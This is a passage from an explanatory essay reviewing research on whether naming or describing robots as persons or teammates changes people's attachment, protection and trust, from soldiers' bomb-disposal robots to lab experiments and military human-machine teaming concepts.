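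Soldiers' accounts cannot separate attachment to these robots from their usefulness, because the robots had kept their operators alive. Wade said that he looked after Fido as well as he looked after his teammates, but in the same answer he added that if anything happened to the robot "it was your turn". Soldiers also had practical reasons to go out and fetch a robot, though doing so can look like devotion. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that technicians sometimes had to walk to a robot that had got stuck or lost its connection, even though they had sent it so that nobody would have to go there. Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* gives one reason not to leave a robot behind: Iraqi insurgents captured bomb-disposal robots for their own use. It is similarly unclear why soldiers later recovered ground robots in Ukraine. This uncertainty is one reason why a simulation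 at the US Air Force Academy, where researchers could control the conditions, is useful alongside soldiers' accounts.

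## Laboratory tests of whether a description makes people spare a robot, 2013 to 2023

Bomb-disposal teams chose their own names for their robots, so their accounts can't show whether naming a robot made anyone more reluctant to lose it. Laboratory experiments can test this because they assign descriptions at random. Researchers have given people a chance to hit a robot, sacrifice it, pay for its repair or interrupt its game. A humanlike description made people more protective of the robot in some of these experiments, made no difference in others, and made them treat it worse in one.

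### Frank and the mallet

In the mallet experiment by Darling and colleagues, participants first watched a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy, run about or lie still. About a third of them then read a story that personified the toy: "Frank is really friendly but he gets distracted easily". It added that he liked to play and that his favourite colour was red. Another third read about an "object" that had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then told each participant to strike "Frank" or "the object".

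People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds after Frank's story, 6.06 seconds after the object's story and 3.53 seconds without a story. The difference between the two stories was not significant, so adding a name and a personality to a plain history had no detectable effect. Soldiers' robots often had both a history and a name. For example, the TALON that nearly drove itself into the Tigris already had a history when it was named.

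The effects of both stories were barely statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.045 and 0.047. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. A one-tailed test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction beforehand, as they had, but a story could also have made people strike the robot sooner, for instance if they found Frank irritating.

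The picture changes in the split by movement, which the researchers made only after the fact. These are the average hesitations in seconds, with the two stories combined:

| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Still robot | 6.45 | 2.58 |
| Moving robot | 5.05 | 4.44 |

The difference for the still robot has much stronger statistical support. Its p-value was below 0.004, and even double that would pass the threshold of 0.0125 required after correcting for four comparisons. But each of the six original groups had only 16 to 18 people, and the 2.58 seconds comes from just one of them. If that group happened to include some unusually quick people, the stories' effect would look larger than it is.

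Darling and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak effect on the moving robot, but the experiment can't be used to decide between them. Some participants disliked insects, and the toy's scuttling may have put them off. Others may have expected more of Frank than the toy's simple movements, which would be a mild version of the disappointment that Groom and Nass predicted for robots called teammates.

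The experiment offers slightly better evidence on why people hesitated. Among those who saw the robot sitting still, empathic concern (a tendency to feel compassion for others) correlated with hesitation at 0.37 if they had read a story and −0.12 if they hadn't. If people had hesitated only to protect the lab's property, the story should have made no difference. The toy was also cheap enough for the researchers to give one to every participant, although people may not have known this while they were holding the mallet. One participant reported sympathy for Frank because they had also been at the lab for a few months.

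Still, this result comes from about 50 people, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached significance. The description included Frank's favourite colour, which suggested that somebody at the lab was fond of him, so compassionate participants may have hesitated out of concern for that person rather than for the robot. A few seconds' hesitation is also far from sparing a robot, since a soldier who paused for six seconds and then sent it towards a bomb would still lose it.

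### A robot with feelings against a group of people

In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen of Radboud University in the Netherlands and her colleagues tested whether a story that gives a robot human qualities makes people less willing to sacrifice it to save human lives. Soldiers who mourned their robots partly motivated the study, according to the university's announcement, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019). Participants read about a group of injured people who would die unless the participant sacrificed one individual, who was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. Some participants first read a neutral story about the individual, and others first read one that gave it human qualities.

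The more human the story made the robot, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a statement from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers worked, reports that many said they would let the injured people die instead. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a commentary on the study, adds that participants still sacrificed robots more readily than humans. It also describes a second experiment, in which participants were more protective of the robot when the story gave it feelings than when the story gave it agency.

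Like the question about which robot to save in an earthquake, the dilemma asks people only to imagine a sacrifice. They may choose differently when a real person is injured in front of them, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that a description can make people protect a machine even when doing so causes serious harm.

The stories also gave the robot feelings, rather than only describing the same machine in warmer words. Readers normally accept the facts of a hypothetical case, so a participant who reads that a robot suffers is judging a robot that suffers. Sparing it may be a mistake, but it is a moral judgement about a being with feelings. A soldier with a real robot can doubt that it feels anything, and the technicians Carpenter interviewed were sure that theirs were machines. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what people think they owe a machine with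 feelings than of whether a description can convince them that a machine has feelings.

People's willingness to protect a robot may also be a poor measure of their trust in it. According to *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, an IO+ news article about Nijssen's doctoral research, adults in that research were more inclined to save a humanlike robot but distrusted it when their own lives were at stake.

### Asking for money and signatures

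Onnasch and Roesler (2019), in *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, gave participants either a humanlike or a functional description of NAO, a small robot with a head, arms and legs. After doing a task with the robot, participants could donate money to save it from malfunctioning. Those who had read the humanlike description were less willing to donate.

Onnasch and Roesler suspected that the humanlike description had distracted people from the practical reason for the repair. In a second experiment, they stated explicitly how the robot helped with the task, and the disadvantage disappeared. This fits the rival explanation that people protect machines because the machines are useful. A story like Frank's may even make people less willing to protect a robot if it leaves them unsure what they would lose.

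The humanlike description didn't make people see NAO as more humanlike in either experiment, perhaps because NAO already has a humanlike body and a paragraph of text could add little. The experiments therefore show what happened when people read different descriptions, but they can't show how people would treat a robot they had come to regard as humanlike.

Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, therefore varied the body as well. They randomly assigned 180 people to do an online task with either Pepper, a robot with a head and arms, or Panda, an industrial robot arm. Half the participants read a description of the robot as "Charlie", a "he" with a personal story. The others read about "the robot" and its technical features, such as its cameras. Everyone then solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger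 disc on a smaller one. The six-disc version takes at least 63 moves. The robot showed each move in a video, and the participant carried it out on screen.

Afterwards participants could write in the robot's guestbook, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or move on. Learning from the donation experiments, the researchers explained in both versions what the sensor was for. In one, it would help the robot detect obstacles, and in the other it would help Charlie recognise game pieces "when playing with his friends".

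| Description | Signed the petition | Wrote in the guestbook | Moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 45 | 12 | 33 |
| The robot | 41 | 13 | 36 |

Neither the description nor the robot's body made a significant difference to these choices. A majority in every comparison did something for the robot, perhaps because it was so easy. One participant who had met Charlie said it "costs me nothing" to do something good for him. Such an easy gesture may be weak evidence that people want to protect the robot, since people with no attachment to it might do the same out of politeness or an interest in technology.

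The description didn't change how humanlike people thought the robot's capabilities were, either. But their comments showed that they had noticed it. Several called the robot Charlie and wanted him to enjoy more games, while those who had read the technical version wrote about speed and efficiency. They used the description's vocabulary without acting differently, just as a soldier can call a TALON robot Elly and still regard it as expendable.

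Participants who generally attributed human traits to technology reported more empathy with the robot. This tendency was the strongest predictor of empathy, accounting for about 10% of the variation. The analysis was exploratory, and both measures were questionnaires about similar feelings, so some correlation was likely. Still, the result suggests one reason why soldiers in the same unit could disagree about the same machine.

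### Meeting the robot in person

In both studies, the description did not make the robot seem more humanlike. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, found a description that did, but its effect shrank when people met the robot.

In the first experiment, just under 80 people online each saw a photograph of the robot NAO and read one of two descriptions. The descriptions gave the same facts, but one presented the robot as having more of a mind. Participants rated the robot's capacities, including agency and feeling, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.79 with the high-mind description and 2.14 with the low-mind one, a difference of 0.76 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a few lines of text. In a second online experiment, people who saw a video of NAO behaving sociably credited it with more of a mind than people who saw it behave mechanically.

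The researchers then brought 99 people into a laboratory at Uppsala University in Sweden. Each read either the high-mind or the low-mind description and played the Tower of Hanoi with a real NAO, which behaved either sociably or mechanically. Afterwards, the average mind rating was 2.50 with the high-mind description and 2.31 with the low-mind one, which was not a significant difference. Moral concern for the robot, which is closer to willingness to spare it, averaged 5.13 and 5.12. The robot's social behaviour made no significant difference to either measure.

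Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a real encounter gives people many more clues about a robot's mind, so any single clue counts for less. This is plausible, but their data don't establish it. When they combined the experiments and tested directly whether the description had a weaker effect in person than online, the p-value was 0.069. The two settings also differed in when participants rated the robot. The online participants did so while the description was still on their screen, whereas the students did so after a game, by which time they may have half forgotten it.

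The experiments could also have missed a small effect. The difference in mind ratings at Uppsala was about a quarter of a standard deviation, in the predicted direction. In the experiment by Schömbs and colleagues, people who read about Charlie reported more empathy, also by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.071). Neither result alone is evidence of an effect. But an experiment would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and these had 99 and 180.

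The experiments suggest that a description matters most to people who know little else about the robot. Nijssen's participants had only a text and the robot's appearance. Darling's participants watched a toy briefly and never worked with it. In the two Tower of Hanoi studies, people followed a robot's instructions for a whole game, and by the end they could judge it from their own experience. A bomb-disposal technician who had driven the same robot for four months would have far more experience with it. The first donation experiment is an exception, because the description still made a difference after a shared task, though in the opposite direction.

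### What people say to Mox and Tega

A description may change how people speak to a robot, even if it doesn't make them sacrifice anything for it. Two small experiments at the MIT Media Lab tested this with robots that an experimenter secretly operated.

In *Social agent or machine?*, Kory and Kleinberger (2013) introduced 16 adults to Mox, a fluffy robot with an animated face. For half of them, chosen by coin toss, the experimenter talked directly to the robot ("Hey, Mox, wake up!"). For the others, she talked about it, saying she would now turn the machine on. She poked the robot's face in both cases. Participants then chatted with Mox and helped it sort plastic animals.

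People who had heard the social introduction spoke an average of 27.8 words in the opening conversation, compared with 11.0 for the others. When the experimenter later interrupted Mox's turn in the game and said it was time to put the robot away, Mox protested. Seven of the eight people in the social group spoke to the robot or let it finish, but only two of the six in the machine group did.

These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test the researchers used, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between seven and two. That count also includes people who spoke to the robot without sparing it anything, such as the participant who denied Mox its turn and said, "Someone else will be along soon, Mox." The introductions also differed in their instructions. The social one said "You two will chat together",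 while the machine one warned that the system would analyse what people said, so people may have chatted more after the social introduction because it told them to.

The abstract of Kory and Kleinberger (2014) attributes the extra speech to people who "perceived the robot more socially". But the researchers varied how Mox was introduced and did not control how people perceived it, and on their questionnaire they found no significant difference in perception between the two groups. The introduction may have shown people how to talk to the robot without changing what they believed about it.

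Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, made a similar comparison with 22 children aged three to seven. An adult introduced a robot called Tega either as a "new friend" or as a robot that would give directions. The children looked at odd pictures with Tega and then played a sorting game, until the adult interrupted the robot's turn and said Tega had to go back in its box.

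This time the introduction made no significant difference to how much the children talked, whether they said goodbye or whether they thought Tega should finish its turn. Most children thought it was fine to put Tega in the box, some because the box was its home. They also tended to accept that grown-ups were allowed to decide. This makes the test weak, because a child may sympathise with a robot and still not contradict an adult.

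The researchers did find differences in where the children looked, but in opposite directions. Children introduced to the robot as a machine looked at it more during the pictures (46.2% of the time against 33.8%), and those introduced to it as a friend looked at it more during one turn of the sorting game (48.5% against 19.5%). The researchers suggested that children looked at the machine because it was novel and at the friend because people look at those they are talking to. If either reason could explain more looking, gaze doesn't show which introduction made the robot more of a companion.

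More than half the parents in the friend group remarked, without being asked, that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, while no parents in the machine group did. But in the recordings, the two groups of children spoke roughly the same amount.

### What 78 studies found together

In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. The studies had about 6,000 participants and yielded 187 effect sizes, standardised measures of how much difference a humanlike feature made. On average, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect, but most of the studies measured how people perceived a robot. Schömbs and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as showing that likeability accounts for most of the benefit.

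The meta-analysis found that making robots more humanlike had no positive effect on empathy, perceived safety or task performance. Trust was not among these exceptions, so humanlike features may do more for trust than for empathy, the feeling that would lead people to protect a robot. This doesn't show that a humanlike description raises trust, because the analysis also covered humanlike looks and behaviour. The benefits were consistent for social robots, such as companions, but much less so for robots in other kinds of work. They may therefore not extend to bomb-disposal robots, whose design is very different from a companion's.

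Roesler worked on the donation experiments, the meta-analysis and the Charlie study, so these three findings against humanlike descriptions are not independent. But Wallkötter and colleagues got similar results elsewhere, as did the researchers who tested Tega, and all the experimenters had predicted that the descriptions would work.

### Why a personified robot is not the same as a teammate

Most of these descriptions were of the robot itself: its name, tastes, past, or ability to feel. A role label describes the robot's place in the work. The Army recruitment video that called a TALON "our fourth member" gave the robot a place on the team but no personality. Calling a robot Danielle, as the bomb-disposal team did, gave it a name and a sex but didn't by itself make it a colleague. "New friend", the phrase for Tega, falls somewhere in between because it describes a relationship but not a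 job.

In the Charlie study, Schömbs and colleagues asked participants to place the robot on a line from "tool" to "team member", expecting that a name and a life story would move the ratings towards "team member". The ratings with the two descriptions were almost identical (p = 0.993), and every group put the robot closer to "tool". One participant wrote "Really good work colleague!", but Charlie's story had not made the others see him that way. The robot's rigid role probably contributed to these ratings, since it showed its moves at a fixed pace and could not react to unexpected actions by the participant.

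*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes a robot's humanlike design from the human traits that users attribute to it. The same distinction applies to descriptions. The writer of an introduction can give a robot a name and a story, but the reader decides whether to credit it with a character. Onnasch and Roesler changed the words used to describe NAO without changing how readers perceived it, and Hoffmann and colleagues called an AI a "teammate" without persuading their participants that it was one.

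Personification and a teammate label could also have opposite effects on protection. If people believe that a robot can suffer, they have a reason to keep it out of danger. A teammate doesn't need to be able to suffer. Soldiers expect human teammates to share the risk, so someone could see a robot's full membership in the team as a good reason to send it in first. On the other hand, "teammate" draws attention to what the robot contributes, which people seem to have missed in the first donation experiment. The word might make people more willing to pay for repairs than a charming life story would, without making them any fonder of the machine.

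A proper test would need four groups, with the robot given a name and a life story in the first, membership of the team in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth. All four groups would need the same facts about what the robot can do and what it would cost to replace. Experiments that assign a robot to a person's own team come closer to testing the label than the story of Frank does. The Air Force Academy simulation comes closer to testing risk than a petition does.

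## What sharing a team with a robot does to trust and attachment, 2008 to 2026

Unlike the life story given to Frank, the toy robot, putting a robot on someone's team tells them only whose side it is on. According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, that may be enough to change how they treat it. People draw part of their sense of who they are from their groups, so they favour those groups, even when membership is arbitrary. In Tajfel's best-known experiments, researchers said they were grouping schoolboys by which of two painters the boys preferred, but assigned the groups at random. The boys didn't know who else was in their group and couldn't win anything for themselves, yet they awarded more money to its members than to other boys.

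If people extend this habit to machines, they might protect a robot that has no face, name or history, just because it is on their team.

### Deciding who hears the loudest noise

In 2017, Fraune, Šabanović and Smith ran a game between two teams, each with two people and two robots. The winners decided how loud a blast of noise each player would hear, and they gave louder blasts to the people on the other team than to the robots on their own team. Fraune repeated the experiment with 81 students at New Mexico State University in *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020) to find out whether it mattered how humanlike the robots were.

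The students introduced themselves at a table, and the experimenter randomly divided them into a red team and a blue team. They received armbands in their team's colour and met their two robot teammates, which also wore armbands. For 45 students, the robots were NAOs, which greeted them in English. The other 36 met iRobot Creates, which have the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

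The players then went to separate rooms and guessed the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. Each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses, and the closer team won the round. One of the winners set the noise for all eight players, including themselves, on a scale from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of 5. A chart marked 120 decibels as the threshold of pain. The experimenter had told the students that the robots heard much as people do and found loud noise about as unpleasant. In reality, a computer simulated the other players, and no student heard anything above 100 decibels.

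Nobody could give two players the same volume, so a student who spared a robot had to give somebody else a louder blast. That makes the game a more direct test of protection than a petition or a donation. Each student's robot and human teammates were also chosen at random.

Students gave much softer blasts of noise to their own team than to the other team (F = 113.06), and somewhat softer blasts to humans than to robots (F = 17.46). In Fraune's direct comparison, robot teammates got softer blasts than human opponents (F = 24.33). All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between robot teammates and human opponents was not significantly smaller for beeping robots than for talking NAOs.

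The students spared their robot teammates despite liking them only about as much as their human opponents (5.64 against 5.57 on a scale from 1 to 7). They thought the robots were less able to feel, at 3.67 against 5.46. (These are the averages reported in the article, though its text has the comparison reversed.) But they felt more like part of a group with the robots, at 4.49 against 3.73. People may therefore protect a machine on their team without being fond of it or believing that it has much of a mind. However, the students rated the robots' pain from the noise about as high as the opponents', perhaps because of what the experimenter had told them. Someone who was sure that a robot couldn't mind the noise might be less willing to hurt a person to spare the robot.

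Usefulness may again explain this. Students who thought a robot teammate was more useful gave it softer blasts (a correlation of −0.33), and those who felt more part of a group also gave softer blasts, though this link was slightly weaker (−0.26). But the game never showed them individual players' guesses, so they couldn't have judged a robot's usefulness by how well it played. Some may have rated the robot as useful because it was on their team.

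The game doesn't isolate the effect of the word "teammate", because team members also won or lost together. In the 1996 experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon, a shared evaluation made a difference and a team name didn't, but Fraune's students got an armband and a shared result at once. Some of them may also have been playing to win, hoping that a loud blast would spoil an opponent's next guess. Retaliation is a less likely reason. The computer made opponents' blasts louder than teammates', but in the earlier version students favoured their own team before they had heard any noise from the other players. The students could also spare a robot by giving a stranger the louder blast, whereas a soldier who goes out to fetch a ground robot takes the risk himself.

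Sharing a group with a robot can also change people's opinion of it, even when there is no contest. In an online experiment with 62 people, Stiber, Gao and colleagues found that a non-social exercise before the main task could create a group tie with a robot. Participants then considered it a better and more committed teammate than a robot from outside the group, although the two behaved identically.

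### Building the robot and naming the team

Sangseok You and Lionel Robert (2019), in *Trusting Robots in Teams*, studied a different kind of tie, in which people identify with a particular robot as an extension of themselves. An Army sergeant in Carpenter's interviews had described his robot similarly. The researchers put 108 people into 54 teams, each with two people and two Lego robots they drove by remote control. The teams raced to deliver five small water bottles. One robot carried the bottles to a halfway point and the other took them the rest of the way, so neither person could finish alone. The fastest team won $100.

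To get participants to identify with their robot, the researchers had some of them assemble it from a kit. To get participants to identify with their team, the researchers had some pairs invent a team name, put on university basketball jerseys and dress their robots in matching clothes made for six-month-old babies. Some teams did both and some did neither. Afterwards everyone rated their trust in the robots and in their human partner on a scale from 1 to 5.

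| | Trust in the robots | Trust in the human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Built their robots | 2.76 | 3.81 |
| Did not build them | 2.42 | 3.79 |
| Team name and jerseys | 2.68 | 3.98 |
| No team name or jerseys | 2.49 | 3.61 |

Building a robot significantly raised trust in the robots but not in the partner, while the team name and jerseys did the reverse. Trust in the robots was highest in teams with both, so a team identity may add to that trust once people already have a tie to the machine. But building a robot also teaches people how it works, and they may have trusted it more for that reason than because they saw it as part of themselves.

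Teams whose trust in their robots was one standard deviation higher tended to finish faster by 0.27 standard deviations. The figure for trust in the human partner was 0.23, which fell short of significance. You and Robert concluded that trust in the robots improved performance and trust between the humans didn't, but the two figures are nearly the same. The faster times may also have raised trust, rather than the other way around, because the experimenters told each team its time before handing out the questionnaire, and people who have just heard that they did well are likely to think better of their robot. The researchers don't report whether the teams that built their robots were faster, which would be the most direct test.

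Their study of attachment has a similar weakness. According to the University of Michigan's *Humans and robots*, 57 teams did the bottle task and then rated statements such as "This robot is dear to me". More attached teams performed better and were more willing to keep working together. The team name and jerseys had only a marginally significant effect on attachment. Sangseok You suggested that companies such as Amazon should encourage employees to feel some attachment to their robots. This goes further than the evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned which teams built their robots and which wore jerseys, but couldn't assign attachment. Teams may have both finished faster and grown more attached because their robot worked well.

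### Telling people to treat a partner as a teammate

None of these experiments varied only the description. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, came closer. Sixty people played a game designed to train US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. Half had a human partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The others believed their partner was an autonomous system, and an unattended computer ran at the next desk. In each half, the researchers told some players that their partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the rest that the partner was a tool they could direct or bypass.

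Shaw (2022), *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, is project leader Tyler Shaw's report to the US Air Force, which funded the work. Players whose partner was described as a "teammate" rather than a tool gave higher ratings on six of ten questionnaire measures, including trust, cohesion and confidence, but they didn't score higher in the game. The effect of the wording did not detectably differ between human and machine partners, so being told to use a partner as a tool may lower trust in either kind. With only 15 players in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in scores.

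Another 60 people took part in a second experiment on team building. Before the missile game, some completed an online exercise in which they set goals and clarified each partner's role, while the others played a cooperative version of Tetris. The goal-setting group gave higher ratings on nine of the ten measures, including trust, and this time they also did better in all three of the game's scoring categories.

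Shaw attributed the better scores to a better social relationship between the partners. A simpler explanation is that people play better when they have settled their goals and responsibilities. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group did the exercise with a partner described as a tool. Operators might get the same benefit from planning how to use ordinary equipment.

Another of Shaw's experiments suggests that people may step in to do a machine's job even when it is on their team. Thirty participants each defended one zone of a map with simulated aircraft while an "autonomous team member" defended the zone next to it. They started with $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 of it for a poor score. A participant gained 50 points if the machine destroyed one of the more valuable enemies in its own zone, but only 30 for stepping in to destroy it. Participants with $40 at stake still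 stepped in more often than those with $10 at stake. Everyone had the same kind of teammate, so the experiment didn't test the label, but it shows that people may rely on a teammate less when a mistake would cost them more.

### Explaining what the robot is for

Groom and Nass had argued that robots fail as teammates, and Groom then tested whether it helps to tell people a robot's role in advance. In *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing* (Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011), 84 students watched a news report about a deadly tornado and then imagined that they were trapped under rubble. In an online simulation, a rescue robot drove up and spoke to them. For some students, a human controller spoke through the robot. For others, the robot passed on the controller's information, and for a third group it gave advice of its own. Only some of the students had read and heard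 an explanation of the robot's role beforehand.

The robot offered students six choices between two similar videos, such as one on breathing techniques and one on daydreaming. Each time, it said that people should usually watch the first but recommended the second. Students who had received the explanation followed the recommendation 3.57 times on average, compared with 3.12 times for the others. They were also more confident of being rescued, with a score of 8.30 out of 10 compared with 7.42.

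Groom and colleagues took this as evidence that framing increases trust, but the effect on behaviour was small. The researchers varied which video the robot recommended, so someone who ignored the robot and chose by taste would still have picked its recommendation about three times out of six. Students given no explanation picked it barely more often than that. The study also compared an explanation with none, so it doesn't show that one role inspires more trust than another.

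The explanation did affect how students saw the robots' roles. Without it, they rated the three robots' independence almost equally, from 4.25 to 4.61 out of 10, although one robot said "I recommend" and another said that the controller recommended. With it, the ratings ranged from 3.00 to 6.04. Students seem to have noticed a robot's role only when they were told what it was.

Workers' trust in a robot may depend more on what they expect it to do to their jobs than on whether it sounds like a person. Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, studied workers with no experience of cobots, which are industrial robots that can work next to people without a safety barrier. The workers rated their trust online before and after reading about a cobot. The descriptions varied in how humanlike the cobot seemed and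 whether it would cooperate or compete with employees. A humanlike description raised trust only when workers saw the relationship as cooperative, perhaps because workers who expect a robot to take their jobs have little reason to trust it more for resembling a colleague.

The result did not recur in a second experiment, reported in Kopp's German dissertation on trust in robots and the influence of wording, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing* (2022). Students worked with a real cobot in a laboratory. The descriptions didn't significantly change how they saw the robot, but working with it raised their trust considerably. Wallkötter and colleagues found something similar when people met NAO in person. Kopp's two experiments are hard to compare because both the participants and the setting changed, and the students knew more about robots and had different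 attitudes to them.

Kopp also found in preliminary studies that many employees feared losing their jobs, and that their trust in a cobot depended partly on whether they trusted the people introducing it. Workers may therefore react differently to a cobot being called "your new colleague" if the manager saying it has just cut staff.

*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,150 people in Germany read a positive or negative mock newspaper article about cobots' effects on accidents, job security or workers' autonomy. The articles changed people's ratings of the risks, benefits and overall value of working with robots. After a negative article, people who saw high risks also gave less weight to the benefits. The experiment measured only attitudes, and the articles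 gave people much more information than a role label does.

### What changed feelings and what changed performance

The experiments on teams had fairly consistent results. The first and fourth rows of this table come from the 1996 computer experiment.

| What the researchers changed | Feelings towards the machine | Behaviour or performance |
|---|---|---|
| A team name | No effect found | No effect found on taking its advice |
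| A team name and matching jerseys | No clear effect on trust | Effect on speed not reported |
| "Teammate" instead of "tool", with an appeal to team performance | More trust and cohesion | No difference in scores |
| A shared evaluation | Stronger sense of being a team | More readiness to take its advice |
| Membership of a competing team, with a shared result | Stronger sense of being a group | Softer noise than for human opponents |
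| Building the robot | More trust | Effect on speed not reported |
| Setting goals and clarifying roles | More trust and cohesion | Higher scores |

Only the goal-setting exercise clearly improved performance, and it gave people something they could use in the game.

The teammate instructions in Walliser's experiment changed players' feelings, which the name "blue team" had not, most likely because the instructions contained more than a label. They asked players to work for the team's result, as the shared evaluation had done in 1996, while the tool instructions allowed players to bypass their partner. If that is right, a company that calls its software a teammate but judges each employee alone should expect a smaller effect than Walliser found.

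The cause of protection is harder to identify, because only Fraune's game tested it and the game combined a team identity with a shared result. A version in which players wore team armbands but scored points only for themselves could separate the two. If players still spared their robots, that would be much stronger evidence that belonging to the same team is enough to make people protect them.

Telling people how accurate a machine is seems to calibrate their trust better than telling them its place on the team. In another experiment by Shaw, 161 students supervised four simulated drones. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the others were always right. Students who didn't know this trusted all four about equally. Those who knew the accuracy rates and received feedback after each decision trusted the unreliable drone less than the others, but their performance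 with the reliable drones still suffered somewhat.

### What human colleagues may lose

Adding a robot to a team may also change how people feel about the team. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two groups of Americans (1,003 and 969 people) imagined starting a new job, some on an all-human team and others on a team that included robots. People identified less with the teams that included robots. Because they only imagined the job, their feelings might change after a few weeks of working with a robot that did the dull tasks.

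A weaker bond between the humans could matter even if the work went well. In the bottle race, people who trusted their human partner more were more satisfied with the teamwork, by 0.34 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust. The link between satisfaction and trust in the robots was 0.20 and could have been due to chance, but the two figures are too close to conclude that the links differ in strength.

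The rescue simulation suggests a similar trade-off. Students were less afraid with the robot that gave its own advice than with the one that spoke for its controller (3.86 against 5.45 out of 10), but they felt more alone with it (7.48 against 6.54). Groom and colleagues suggested that contact with people outside the rubble eased loneliness more than a robot's company did. A hospital or an army that presents a robot as a companion might therefore make people calmer but also make them feel more cut off from the humans behind it.

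People outside the team can lose too, as the human opponents in the noise game did. Trust can also put privacy at risk. In the University of Michigan's account of the attachment study, Robert warned that people who trust a robot as they trust a colleague may forget it is recording them and do things in front of it that their employer would not accept.

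## How armies came to design for human-machine teams, 2011 to 2026

While psychologists were testing team names and matching jerseys, military researchers were using the word "teammate" for machines that hardly existed yet. For them the word described a goal for engineers, which was to build robots and aircraft that could decide how to carry out an order, report back and adjust when the plan changed. Researchers in later programmes have studied in some detail how to give soldiers and pilots the right amount of trust in such machines, but have paid little attention to the effects of the word itself.

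### From remote control to teammates

In *From Tools To Teammates* (2011), Phillips, Ososky and colleagues argued that people who work with intelligent robots in dangerous jobs need an accurate mental model of the robots. A soldier who overestimates a robot may give it a job it can't do, and one who underestimates it may not use it.

The ground robots of the time were capable of little teamwork. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2012), in *The importance of shared mental models and shared situation awareness*, described them as largely remote-controlled tools that extended their operators' reach and kept them out of danger. Teaming would require more capable robots and a better understanding of which principles of human teamwork apply to human-robot teams. A related paper, *Building Appropriate Trust In Human-Robot Teams*, argues that designers should calibrate people's trust in a robot team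 member instead of simply maximising it.

The idea had reached British defence planners by 2018, when the UK Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note looking ahead to 2035. The note used "team" for any effective combination of people, AI and robots. One of its examples is a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters because they were better at directing their machines, which they could have done without regarding the computers as colleagues.

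The ministry limited the note to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and warned that its assumptions would fail as AI became general. It expected people to stay better than machines at understanding context for a long time, which is much less certain in 2026 than it was then. The language of human-machine teams has lasted better than that expectation. The British Army (2022) used the heading "Generating Human-Machine Teams" for its approach to robotics, and Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, applied the idea to command decisions.

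The US Army tried out human-machine teams at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers in crewed vehicles worked with armed uncrewed ones during live-fire gunnery and training exercises. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues assessed the crews using both gunnery scores and measures of team trust.

### What a machine has to do to count as a teammate

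The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee that advised the US Air Force Research Laboratory, defines a team as a group whose members share a goal, have separate roles and need one another's work. A soldier may depend heavily on a rifle, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a team member, because none has a role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's.

To meet the definition, an engineer has to build a machine that shares the team's goal, behaves predictably, communicates and lets people redirect it. The committee cites three similar principles from NASA research: people and machines should exchange information about goals and reasons, the machine should show what it is doing and why, and the operator should be able to reassign tasks during the work. The experts surveyed in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) also thought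 it important that autonomous teammates accept new guidance when conditions and priorities change.

The committee describes an experiment in which a software agent joined two people to operate a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could hold a simple conversation, but it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed work on each target. Over time they picked up the agent's habits, until coordination broke down across the whole team. Today's language models converse far better, but that alone doesn't ensure they will volunteer the right information at the right moment.

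In a 2022 review of research on human-autonomy teams, O'Neill and colleagues added a minimum level of autonomy, level five on the ten-level scale that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. At level four, a computer suggests an action. At level five, it carries out the action if a person approves, and at level ten, it acts without regard to people. A TALON under radio control is well below that minimum, whatever its operator calls it. Software that drafts an email and sends it when the user clicks "approve" arguably meets it.

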